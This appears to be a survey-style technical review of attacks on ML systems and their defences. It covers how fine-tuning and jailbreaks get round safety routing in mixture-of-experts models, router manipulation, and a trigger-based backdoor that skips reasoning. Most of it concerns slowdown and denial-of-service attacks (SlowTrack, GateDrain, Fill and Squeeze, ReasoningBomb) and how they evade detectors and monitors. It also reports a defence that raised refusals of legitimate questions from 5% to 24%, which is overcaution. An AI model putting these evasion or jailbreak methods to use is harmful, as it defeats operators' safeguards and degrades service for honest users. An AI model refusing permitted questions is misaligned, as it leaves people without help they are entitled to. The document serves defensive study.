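Whether an MoE model refuses a harmful request can depend on a few of its experts. Fine-tuning can change how often the router chooses those experts, even when the new training data is harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, therefore add a penalty for changes in the routing of harmful requests:

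L_reg = average of D_KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned)

Here p_original and p_tuned are the router's probabilities for each expert before and after fine-tuning, and D_KL measures how much they differ. The average covers all layers and the last token of each of 100 harmful requests. The method alternates between reducing this penalty and training on the customer's task, which adds about 2% to the training time.

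Kim and colleagues tested it against customers who include harmful examples in their training data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to a standard set of harmful requests. For the last three models, the training data consisted only of harmful examples.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the routing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summarising dialogue | 0 | 62 | 5 |
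| OLMoE, writing database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, writing database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

Stable routing preserves refusals that a model already makes, but doesn't teach it to refuse anything new. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the routing penalty against three kinds of jailbreak. With the penalty, OLMoE's responses were harmless in only 18% to 53% of cases, and Qwen3-30B's in 8% to 13%.

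Updating all the weights on examples of refusals worked much better, making OLMoE's responses almost entirely harmless. But Liang and colleagues found that much of this improvement came from sending jailbreaks to different experts. When they forced the retrained model to use its original routing while reading the prompt, the share of harmless responses fell to between 54% and 61%, so the experts that had produced harmful answers were still partly unsafe.

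The RASA method finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than plain versions of the same requests do. It trains only those experts to refuse, with the routing fixed, and then trains the router to treat both versions alike. With the original routing restored, 94% to 96% of responses remained harmless.

They also built an adaptive attack to get a harmful answer while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. This is good evidence that the defence resists the most obvious workaround, although it comes from one attack on one model. RASA generalises less well to jailbreaks missing from its training. When Qwen3-30B was trained on only one kind, in some cases fewer than a fifth of its responses to another kind were harmless. Training on all three kinds made every tested response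 harmless, but raised refusals of legitimate questions from 5% to 24%.

Other methods are meant to make refusals depend less on particular components. *SEAL* (2026) trains safety behaviour into shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. The trained weights therefore always run, but the other experts may still outweigh their influence. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) spreads refusal across many neurons by disabling the most important ones during training and randomly switching off others.

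*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes the opposite approach and moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts that a developer can remove. Removing them cut Qwen3.5's score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge from 83% to 32%, and its general knowledge score from 82% to 77%. RMU, an existing method of erasing knowledge, cut the biology score only to 44% but left general knowledge intact. On Gemma 4, RMU did better on both tests.

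Operators can themselves weaken a model's refusals by running fewer experts to save time. Potraghloo and colleagues ran nine models with about two-thirds of the usual number of experts and tested them with a jailbreak. The share of harmful requests answered rose significantly on three models and fell on two others. The increases were 18.4 percentage points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 for OLMoE and 6.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. General knowledge scores on these three models fell by less than two points, so an operator who tested only accuracy could miss the problem.

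Most of the increase came from changes while the models read the prompt and generated their first few tokens. Running all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens kept the change between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points on the three affected models. It also preserved at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at the two batch sizes compared.

### Choosing which model answers

Some services route questions between whole models. A small router scores how much a question would benefit from a strong, expensive model, and sends it there if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise a cheap model answers. Suppose the strong model costs 10 units per question, the cheap one costs 1, and the router sends 20% of questions to the strong one. The average cost is

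0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

An attacker who sends every question to the strong model raises the average to 10, or about 3.6 times the usual cost.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a short piece of text to a question can change which model a router chooses. The attacker computes the text once and can reuse it for many different questions. It worked on open-source and commercial routers, including in black-box attacks. The added text didn't reduce the quality of the answers, and some versions were fluent enough to pass filters that reject improbable text.

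Here the attacker influences which model answers, but not the content of the answer. A customer might do this to get the expensive model's answers at the average price. If someone could instead lower the score of another user's difficult question, for example by planting text in a document, the cheap model would answer it, probably less well.

### Too little reasoning and too much

How much a model reasons can affect whether it resists an attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. In many of the tests, attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and their success rate sometimes fell almost to zero. They also described "think less" attacks, which try to make the model reason less, and "nerd sniping", which leads it to waste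 its reasoning. A provider therefore can't assume that allowing a model to reason more makes it safer, because an attacker may influence how the model uses that reasoning.

*BoT* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning and answer directly when a trigger appears. The attacker controls whether the model reasons, but not which wrong answer it might give. An operator who watches only for unusually long outputs would miss this attack, since it makes outputs shorter.

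How much accuracy a model loses depends on which reasoning it skips. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that models rarely change an answer when they reflect on it. Removing a last round of checking may therefore do little harm, while skipping the steps that produced the answer could do much more. But other work in the survey suggests that reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing.

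Models also use the wrong amount of reasoning when no one is attacking them. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which reasoning got longer as problems got harder, up to a point, and then got shorter even though the models had tokens left. In other experiments, the length of the reasoning often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data more than how much computation it required. An unusually short or long chain of reasoning is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

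Longer reasoning makes answers worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces several such tasks, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by those details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones.

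Attacks that lengthen reasoning can lower accuracy in a similar way, but they also change the content of the reasoning. For example, OverThink's decoy made QwQ-32B fail at programming tasks, but the cause may have been distraction more than length, since most other models kept their accuracy despite thousands of extra tokens. Separating the two would require comparing the attack with equally long reasoning that stays on the original question.

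## When a costly request becomes a failing service

Most of the amplification factors so far describe a single model or one stage of it, but whether anyone notices the extra computation depends on the system around the model. A very large factor may add little delay if the attacked stage normally takes almost no time, while doubling the work can overwhelm a server already close to its limit.

### From one stage to the whole system

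Suppose that a system normally takes time T to respond, that one stage accounts for a share f of that time, and that an attack makes this stage take A times as long. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the whole response takes

1 + f (A − 1)

times as long as usual. In their survey, Gu and colleagues derive a deadline condition from this formula. If the system must respond within a time D, the attack makes it late only if

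A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

For example, a stage that normally takes 6% of the response time has to take about 18 times as long to double the total.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the camera software of self-driving cars, which detects objects in each video frame and then tracks them from frame to frame. The tracker keeps an object for a while after it disappears, because another vehicle may have hidden it briefly. The attack alters the frames so that false objects appear in one part of the picture after another, then reappear just before the tracker would delete them. The tracker accumulates these objects and must compare all of them with each new set of detections.

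On average, tracking time increased by 453.8 times its normal value, and total time by 28.4 times. These increases correspond to A − 1 and f (A − 1) in the formula, so dividing them gives the share of normal time that tracking takes:

28.4 / 453.8 ≈ 0.06

The 6% is an average, and the share differs greatly between trackers. The table shows results for one GPU on MOT17, a standard collection of videos, with the share calculated the same way.

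| Tracker | Increase in tracking time | Increase in total time | Tracking's share of normal time | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 226 times | 51 times | 23% | 1.1 s |
| FairMOT | 280 times | 38 times | 14% | 1.7 s |
| ByteTrack | 169 times | 10 times | 6% | 0.6 s |
| BoT-SORT | 59 times | 25 times | 43% | 4.1 s |

FairMOT's tracking stage slowed down the most, but BoT-SORT took by far the longest to respond. BoT-SORT spends more of its time on tracking and was already the slowest of the four before the attack. Time spent on unaffected work also limited the delay from overloading one processor in a mixture-of-experts model. An attacker who can choose the target has more influence over f, as *AESOP* showed by steering images towards a pipeline's most demanding models.

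### What a late answer does to a car

Ma and colleagues also tested how these delays affect driving by adding them to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with stop signs. SlowTrack caused a crash in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for two earlier attacks on object detection and none without an attack. Against the SORT tracker, the stronger earlier attack delayed perception by 0.4 seconds and caused crashes in 30 to 40% of runs, while SlowTrack delayed it by 1.1 seconds and caused crashes in 90 to 100%.

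This is good evidence that a one-second delay is dangerous for this software, but weaker evidence that an attacker could cause one on a road, because the attacker had full access to the detector and altered the video directly. *SlowPerception* (2024) came closer to a physical attack by projecting the perturbation into the scene and filming it from the viewpoint of a moving car. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, shorter than in its digital tests but still more than a second.

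The result also depends on what the car does when perception is late. Gu and colleagues point out that if the system is designed to stop safely, the delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision.

### A retest of attacks on object detectors

The evidence for attacks on the detection stage alone is weaker. These attacks target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that discards overlapping boxes. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, built a single perturbation that floods NMS with phantom objects while preserving the detection of real ones. *Overload* (2023) attacks NMS on small devices, where it can take significant time, but describes NMS time as negligible on high-end GPUs.

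In *EVADE*, Monteuuis and colleagues retested four attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS). According to Gu and colleagues' survey, attacks optimised for one detector did not transfer to other versions or sizes of the model, or to other datasets. *EVADE* also concludes that the attacks could not make a detector propose enough boxes for NMS on a GPU to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, the result depended on the detector's limit on proposals. NMS could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below 500 milliseconds with the newer YOLOv8.

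The detector's design limits A, and on a GPU that limit is too low for an attack to cause a missed 100-millisecond deadline, even with a better search for perturbations. But many systems have tighter deadlines. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds, so a detector that takes Groundswell's total of 41 milliseconds would fall behind.

*EVADE* measured the attacks by counting the boxes that remained after NMS, which the detector limits. This count doesn't show how many boxes entered NMS or how long NMS took under attack. A per-frame count also can't show how false objects build up in a tracker, which is how SlowTrack causes most of its delay.

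### Why delay climbs steeply near full load

When many users share a server, an attack can delay people whose own requests are perfectly ordinary. If λ requests arrive per second and the server can process μ, its load is ρ = λ/μ. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is

W = ρ / (μ (1 − ρ))

For a server that can process 36.5 requests per second, this gives 27 milliseconds at 50% load, 110 milliseconds at 80%, 247 milliseconds at 90% and 2.7 seconds at 99%. The same extra work therefore does little harm to a half-empty server but a great deal to a nearly full one.

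*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that makes a device send more of its work to the cloud. A small image classifier on the device answers in 1.3 milliseconds. If the probabilities of its two most likely labels differ by less than 0.72, the device treats the answer as uncertain and sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attack narrowed this gap with small changes to the pixels, raising the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

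An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud reached 88.5%, using up to 31 queries per picture. A single perturbation reused on every picture reached 78.8%. But an attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't need to alter them, because nearly half of ordinary pictures go to the cloud anyway. If the attacker picks eight at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one will go there.

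The researchers then simulated 50 requests per second, half of them from the attacker. Without an attack, about 23 of the 50 would go to the cloud, or 63% of its capacity. Under attack, all 25 hostile requests go there along with 11.5 of the honest ones, for a total of 36.5, which is the cloud's entire capacity. The table shows the p99 latency of honest requests processed in the cloud for different arrival patterns.

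| How requests arrive | Without attack | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.5 |
| Regularly, all users at the same moment | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.3 |
| Regularly, at different moments | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 |
| In groups of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.4 |

The factor ranges from 2.3 to 12.8, but the delay under attack is almost the same in every row because the simulated server holds at most 64 requests and rejects new ones when its queue is full. Processing 64 requests at 27.4 milliseconds each takes 1.75 seconds. Halving the queue length gave a factor of 5.2, and doubling it gave 20.3.

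With lighter traffic, the attack raised p99 latency less, by a factor of 1.6 at 30 total requests per second and 2.7 at 40. The simulation left out network delay and used one server that processes pictures one at a time. A real service might process them in batches or add servers when traffic rises, so these factors illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a particular service would behave.

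### Cleaning the pictures or limiting admissions

Gu and colleagues tried to remove GateDrain's perturbations by processing pictures before classification. They tested twelve methods, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing. When the attacker ignored the defence, the best method reduced the share of perturbed pictures sent to the cloud only to 85.6%. An attacker who adapted to the defence brought the share back to at least 99.8% against all twelve. The processing also lowered the small model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points, and some methods sent more of those pictures to the cloud. These results cast doubt on DefQ, the compression defence for early-exit networks, although the tests didn't include it.

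Their own defence, Bounded Escalation, caps admissions to the cloud instead of trying to detect the attack. It gives each account an allowance, reserves half of the queue for authenticated customers, and serves them first. An optional cap applies to all unauthenticated users combined. If the cloud refuses a picture, the user receives the small model's answer.

The table shows what happened when the attacker spread the hostile requests over 250 false identities. Latencies are p99 values, calculated only from requests that the cloud accepted.

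| Defence | Authenticated users | All honest users | Honest unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with overall cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Per-account allowances fail here because each false identity stays within its own limit. Giving authenticated users priority protects them but makes everyone else wait longer than with no defence. The overall cap keeps delays short for the requests it admits, but it rejects more than half of honest unauthenticated requests and lowers estimated accuracy for honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

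The overall cap also provided most of the protection. Used alone, it kept p99 latency at 94 milliseconds but refused 52% of honest unauthenticated requests. The other measures made a large difference only when the overall cap was looser. With the loosest cap tested, adding them held authenticated users' latency at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 milliseconds for the cap alone.

### Filling a language model's memory

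Language model servers generate text for many users at once. In a fixed batch, short answers wait for the longest one to finish. With continuous batching, the server can remove finished requests and admit waiting ones after every token, so a very long answer occupies one place in the batch while other requests continue to move through the remaining places.

Wang and colleagues found that this largely protects other users from attacks on output length. In their test on one GPU with 16 places in the batch, LoopLLM requests made up 50 to 75% of the traffic, but other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

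The protection lasts only while the server has free memory. Every generated token adds to the KV cache, and a request normally holds its cache memory until it finishes. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first one in the queue needs more memory than is free, even small requests behind it wait. If requests already in progress run out of memory, the server evicts the newest one and later recomputes its cache.

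Wang and colleagues' attack, Fill and Squeeze, exploits both rules. The attacker fills the cache with long answers, then sends shorter requests to keep it near its limit, so the server repeatedly evicts and recomputes other users' work. A fuller cache slows each generation step, so the attacker estimates how full it is from the timing of the tokens received. The table gives other users' average time to first token, in seconds.

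| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Not reported |

The paper's abstract reports delays 75 to 742 times those without an attack, while its introduction reports delays 20 to 280 times those of existing attacks. The latter range depends heavily on which existing attack is used for comparison. Compared with sending the same ExtendAttack prompts on a fixed schedule, Fill and Squeeze multiplied the delay by 42 on Qwen3 and 10 on Gemma, but by only 1.2 on the DeepSeek model.

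Enough long outputs can therefore fill a server's memory and block it, even if the attacker doesn't time them carefully. On SGLang, LoopLLM delayed Gemma's first token by 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang reserving memory for each request's expected output.

The delay also falls unevenly on users, which the averages don't show. With ordinary prompts on Qwen3, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more, and those waits account for over a third of the 11-second average. On Gemma, the average was much closer to the 99th-percentile latency of 168 seconds, so long waits were common.

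More memory weakens the attack. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. It also failed on Llama 3.1, which tends to end its answers early and which they limited to 8,192 tokens. On one production system, they observed only whether token timing revealed memory use, and they did not attack any working service. Their estimator was right 68% of the time when two servers shared the traffic, compared with 87% on their own machine.

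Long requests can also reduce how many requests a server completes. If attackers send a share φ of all requests, and each takes A times the usual computation, their share of the server's time is

φA / (φA + 1 − φ)

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, ReasoningBomb puzzles made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of honest requests completed. These shares imply that each puzzle took about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary request.

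### What an attack costs the attacker

An attacker pays to prepare an attack and then pays again for each request, including those that fail. If preparation costs K, each of n requests costs c, and a share s of them succeed, then each success costs

(K/n + c) / s

Suppose preparation costs $10, each request costs one cent, and half of the requests succeed. In an attack of 100 requests, each success costs 22 cents. In an attack of 100,000 requests, each success costs about 2 cents, nearly all of it for the requests. The cost of preparation therefore matters most in small attacks, or when a service changes often enough to make old inputs useless.

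According to Wang and colleagues, writing ordinary-language prompts costs 100 to 500 times less than optimising prompts. White-box optimisation costs the attacker only the electricity to run their own machine, but the resulting prompts transfer poorly to other models, which lowers s. Black-box optimisation adds the price of its queries to K.

To slow a shared server, an attacker has to fill its memory, and money spent without doing so is mostly wasted. A failed attack can therefore cost more than a successful one. In one set of tests on Qwen3, the full Fill and Squeeze attack cost $0.74 and delayed the first token by 12 seconds. Sending only the shorter requests cost $1.19 and did not delay it, because they never filled the memory. On Llama 3.1, the attack cost $3.73 and did not delay the first token either.

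Other users' traffic helps the attacker reach that point. In a test based on records of real traffic, the attack cost 40% less at busy times. But these costs are for small models on a single GPU, and an attack on a large service would need far more requests.

### Overload with and without an attacker

Services also run out of capacity or incur extra costs when nobody is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues report that the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 was disrupted because traffic was heavy and the model's reasoning needed more computation than expected. They cite a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which is weak evidence for the cause. Liu and colleagues mention a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users' polite messages to ChatGPT cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

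Shumailov and colleagues deliberately attacked Microsoft's live translation service as a research experiment. A malicious attack might be hard to distinguish from an accidental overload, because a smaller number of very demanding requests can produce the same queue as a sudden rise in visitors. Operators would need to record how much computation each request and account uses. Even then, heavy use by one account could come from a faulty program that keeps repeating a request.

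## Which defences have been tested, and how well they hold

An operator can limit how much computation each request uses, or try to recognise hostile requests and refuse them. An operator can set a limit without identifying attackers, but it applies to honest users too. Some defences suit only one mechanism. For example, adversarial training and DefQ protect early exits, and rebalancing protects the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Limits, scheduling, shorter reasoning and detection apply more widely.

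### Limits before and after the expensive step

A limit protects a stage only if it acts before the stage does its work. Object detection shows the difference. A detector proposes n candidate boxes, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) sorts them by confidence, keeps the best one, discards the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats. If few boxes overlap, this takes up to

n (n − 1) / 2

comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 candidates. An admission cap that lets only 1,000 candidates into NMS reduces this to about 500,000. An emission cap that shortens the final list to 10 boxes usually leaves all 50 million comparisons in place.

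NMS could stop as soon as it had kept ten boxes, after roughly 100,000 comparisons. But Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that common software, including the routine behind Ultralytics' YOLO detectors, computes the full list first and shortens it afterwards.

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, the EVADE retest of four NMS attacks, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit on reported boxes from 300 to 10. The number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 on unaltered images. The lower limit protects later stages from too many boxes in any one frame, but the result doesn't show that NMS did less work. The researchers chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in any one test photograph, so the same setting would discard real cars and pedestrians on a busy street.

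In text generation, each output token takes one run of the model, so a cap on output tokens also caps the computation used to generate them, but not the computation used to process the prompt.

A time-out limits elapsed time directly. Ultralytics' software, for instance, stops processing a batch once a time limit passes, so the remaining images get no result. The energy threshold that Shumailov and colleagues proposed for sponge examples works similarly and also leaves inputs that exceed it without an answer.

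### What a token limit achieves

Liu and colleagues measured how much a token limit helps against ReasoningBomb. In their simulation, one server handled requests in the order they arrived, and ReasoningBomb puzzles replaced a tenth of the honest requests.

| Limit on response length | Honest requests per minute, without and with the attack | Loss | Server time spent on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
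| 4K tokens | 9.65 → 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K tokens | 8.69 → 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K tokens | 7.89 → 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K tokens | 8.52 → 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

Reducing the limit to an eighth lowered the loss of honest throughput from about half to a little over a quarter. About 10% would be lost even if the puzzles took no more work than ordinary questions, because they replace a tenth of the honest requests. These figures are rough, since the server spent 64.3% of its time on the attack and should have lost about that share of its honest throughput, but lost only about half.

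The honest requests were short factual questions, so the simulation doesn't measure how a low limit would affect difficult ones. DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME contest problems are longer on average than even the 16K limit, which would cut some of them off. For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider the lower limits impractical for many reasoning services.

### A limit inside the tracker

Object tracking provides the clearest evidence that an admission cap can stop an attack. SlowTrack fills a tracker's memory with false objects, and limiting detections per frame doesn't prevent this, because the tracker keeps objects from earlier frames. If the detector reports at most 500 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched objects for 30 frames, the memory can grow towards 15,000 objects.

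Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the limit inside the tracker instead. ByteTrack, the tracker they protected, compares remembered objects with new detections in three stages. TrackShield limits both numbers at each stage, before the comparisons begin. The limits come from ordinary video, and in the main test they allowed at most

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per frame. A separate monitor looks for unusual growth in the number of objects. When it detects some, it restricts the creation of new objects, and if the growth continues, it deletes objects that look false.

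The table shows results on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots.

| Condition | Objects in memory | Mean tracking time | p99 latency, whole pipeline | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
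| Attack, monitor only | 365.0 | 44.2 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits only | 489.7 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The fixed limits produced most of the improvement, cutting tracking time by 91% without having to recognise the attack. They were not enough to meet the 50-millisecond deadline, partly because the tracker still had to store and update the objects it left out of the comparisons. In this version of ByteTrack, many of those objects never expire, so their number kept growing throughout the test.

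On ordinary video, TrackShield lowered a standard tracking score from 57.6 to 56.5. A more sensitive setting of the monitor lowered it to 17.4.

With the defence, the tracker ran on time under attack but missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without it. The monitor contributes to these misses because, while the alarm lasts, it deletes objects that are both young and short of matches, which includes every new object. However, when a further test spared new objects, the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real ones. Its output was also useless without the defence, because it reported 189,508 false objects. Gu and colleagues argue that punctual but degraded output gives a vehicle's fallback system a chance to react, but this requires the fallback system to treat a nearly empty road as a sign of trouble.

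TrackShield does not limit all the work done by a second tracker, BoT-SORT-ReID. This tracker runs a re-identification model, which compares the appearance of objects, on every detection before TrackShield's limits apply. The defence reduced tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, of which re-identification took about 10.85. The limits worked for the comparisons they covered, but the system was still far too slow to drive a car.

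Limiting the detections passed from the detector to the tracker would also protect re-identification. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a test of such a limit against TrackFlood, an attack on trackers behind detectors that don't use NMS. The limit reduced an already small slowdown, from between 1.08 and 1.17 times to between 1.01 and 1.03 times, but it let through only 42 to 67% of the detections in unaltered video.

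### Staying within every limit

Requests can respect each local limit and still overload the whole system. Suppose a service allows an agent 10 steps per request, 5 model calls per step and 4,000 output tokens per call. An ordinary request takes 3 steps, each with one call of 500 tokens, for a total of 1,500 tokens. A hostile request can obey all three limits and generate

10 × 5 × 4,000 = 200,000 tokens.

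If the server can generate 1.2 million tokens per minute, it can handle 800 ordinary requests in that time, or 6 hostile ones.

A limit of 10,000 tokens for the whole request would raise the number of hostile requests needed to 120. But an attacker with 120 accounts could still send one from each, so the operator also needs a limit on all accounts combined, like the overall cap in Bounded Escalation.

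*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a shared account of this kind for a single agent's task. A gateway outside the agent's control reserves tokens, records what each step uses and suspends the task when the budget runs out. The task may then draw on a recovery budget, which all retries share and no failure can reset. If failures could reset it, an attacker could trigger repeated errors to get a new recovery budget each time.

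Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain an attack across an entire system made up of different stages. The buffers in *AESOP*'s traffic pipeline came closest, but the pipeline lost nearly all its data.

### Serving suspicious users last

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a softer control for language model servers. The server gives each user a score and handles requests from users with high scores first. After each request, it compares the running time, GPU use, memory use and text lengths with those of past honest requests. If the request looks abnormal on two separate measures, the server lowers the user's score.

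The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's later answers:

L_user = L_min + (S / S_initial) × (L_max − L_min)

Here S is the user's current score, S_initial is the score of a new user, L_max is the server's ordinary output limit, and L_min is twice the average answer length. If the average answer is 400 tokens and L_max is 8,000, a user whose score has fallen to half its initial value gets a soft limit of 4,400 tokens. Beyond that limit, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text is repetitive, but it doesn't force the model to stop.

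Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models against AutoDoS, an attack that makes models repeat text, and a poisoning attack. The largest gain came under AutoDoS, where PD3F completed nearly 500% more honest requests per unit of time than a server that handles requests in order of arrival, which lets a few long answers delay everyone else. The gain was about 200% over a server that takes turns between users, which avoids some of that delay. When all requests are counted, including the attacker's, PD3F completed between 23% and 160% more than the server that worked in order of arrival.

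Zhang and colleagues say that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack. This is true of most of the six models, and four became somewhat faster. But on Llama 70B, throughput for legitimate requests fell 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38.

PD3F identified the three attacks with an average precision of 0.99 and an average recall of at least 0.98. It does this after the answer has been generated, when the answer's length and processing time are available, which is easier than recognising a hostile prompt on arrival. The first hostile request from each account therefore does its damage before the account's score changes. New accounts start with a full score, so an attacker could exploit this delay by using many accounts.

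### Making models reason less

Other methods, mostly designed to save money on ordinary questions, shorten a model's reasoning. The survey by Gu and colleagues ranks these methods by what they guarantee.

A hard token limit gives the strongest guarantee, because the program running the model enforces it whatever the model does. Statistical stopping rules come next. Conformal Thinking, for example, ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough or when more reasoning seems unlikely to help. The guarantees of such rules are statistical and usually assume that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, but an attacker deliberately sends questions that don't.

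CoT-Valve trains a small set of added weights to adjust how long a model reasons. On school-level word problems, it reduced the average reasoning length from 741 to 225 tokens, with a loss of accuracy below 0.2%. A user can't remove this control by editing the prompt, but the training doesn't guarantee short reasoning on every prompt, so a particular prompt could still cause very long reasoning.

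The last defence is to instruct the model to be brief. Concise CoT tells the model to reason concisely, which shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. TALE estimates how many tokens a question needs and states that budget in the prompt. The model may exceed the budget, and an attacker who controls the prompt can delete or contradict the instruction.

These methods reduce the computation used for ordinary queries, but they can make an attack worse relative to normal use. If average reasoning falls from 741 to 225 tokens and the hard limit stays the same, the largest possible amplification factor more than triples. An operator who then buys less hardware to match the lower average has less spare capacity to absorb an attack.

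### Detectors and ReasoningBomb

Reliable detection would spare honest users the drawbacks of a limit. Liu and colleagues tested detection on prompts aimed at Qwen3-32B. Their input detector combined a perplexity filter with a language model that checked whether a prompt was designed to cause excessive reasoning. Their output detector used a language model to check the first 2,000 tokens of the response for the same problem, and a joint detector raised an alarm if either of the other two did.

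| Prompts | Input detector | Output detector | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OverThink's decoy | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Honest AIME problems | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The detectors caught every example of two older attacks but missed 98.4% to 99.8% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles. The output detector flagged the puzzles only slightly more often than ordinary contest problems, so a flag was almost no evidence of an attack. Given a mix of 100 of these puzzles and 9,900 contest problems, the joint detector would flag about two puzzles and 109 contest problems.

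*Beyond Content Safety* (March 2026) describes a detector that did better on other attacks. A second language model checks each reasoning step as it appears and stops the first model when it finds an error, a loop or a departure from the question. The best version located the first faulty step in 87% of test cases, which included OverThink and Deadlock but not ReasoningBomb.

This result doesn't show that the monitor would catch ReasoningBomb, because a model can work on a pointless puzzle for a long time without making a mistake. The 87% figure also covers only chains of reasoning that contain an error, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt correct reasoning.

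The monitor adds computation because it receives all the earlier steps each time it checks a new one. If a model writes 100 steps of 200 tokens, the monitor processes about a million tokens to check 20,000. Caching would greatly reduce the computation for most of those tokens, but an attack that avoids detection would then increase computation in two models instead of one.

More recent work doesn't suggest that detection has caught up with attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a September 2026 review of web security, calls resource limits an effective defence and lists detecting abnormal prompts as a problem for future research. In November, *Chatter Attack* reported that its attack still worked against various mitigations.

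### When the attacker adapts

In the GateDrain study, attackers who optimised against twelve kinds of image preprocessing defeated all of them. Gu and colleagues include this study in their survey's table, so their statement that no one has evaluated the defences they review against an adaptive slowdown attacker is too strong.

In tests on agents, *Beyond Max Tokens* also adapted its attack to limits on tokens and calls, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried to keep their attack below the growth threshold they used as a defence. The second test is weaker because they ran it offline and designed both the attack and the defence.

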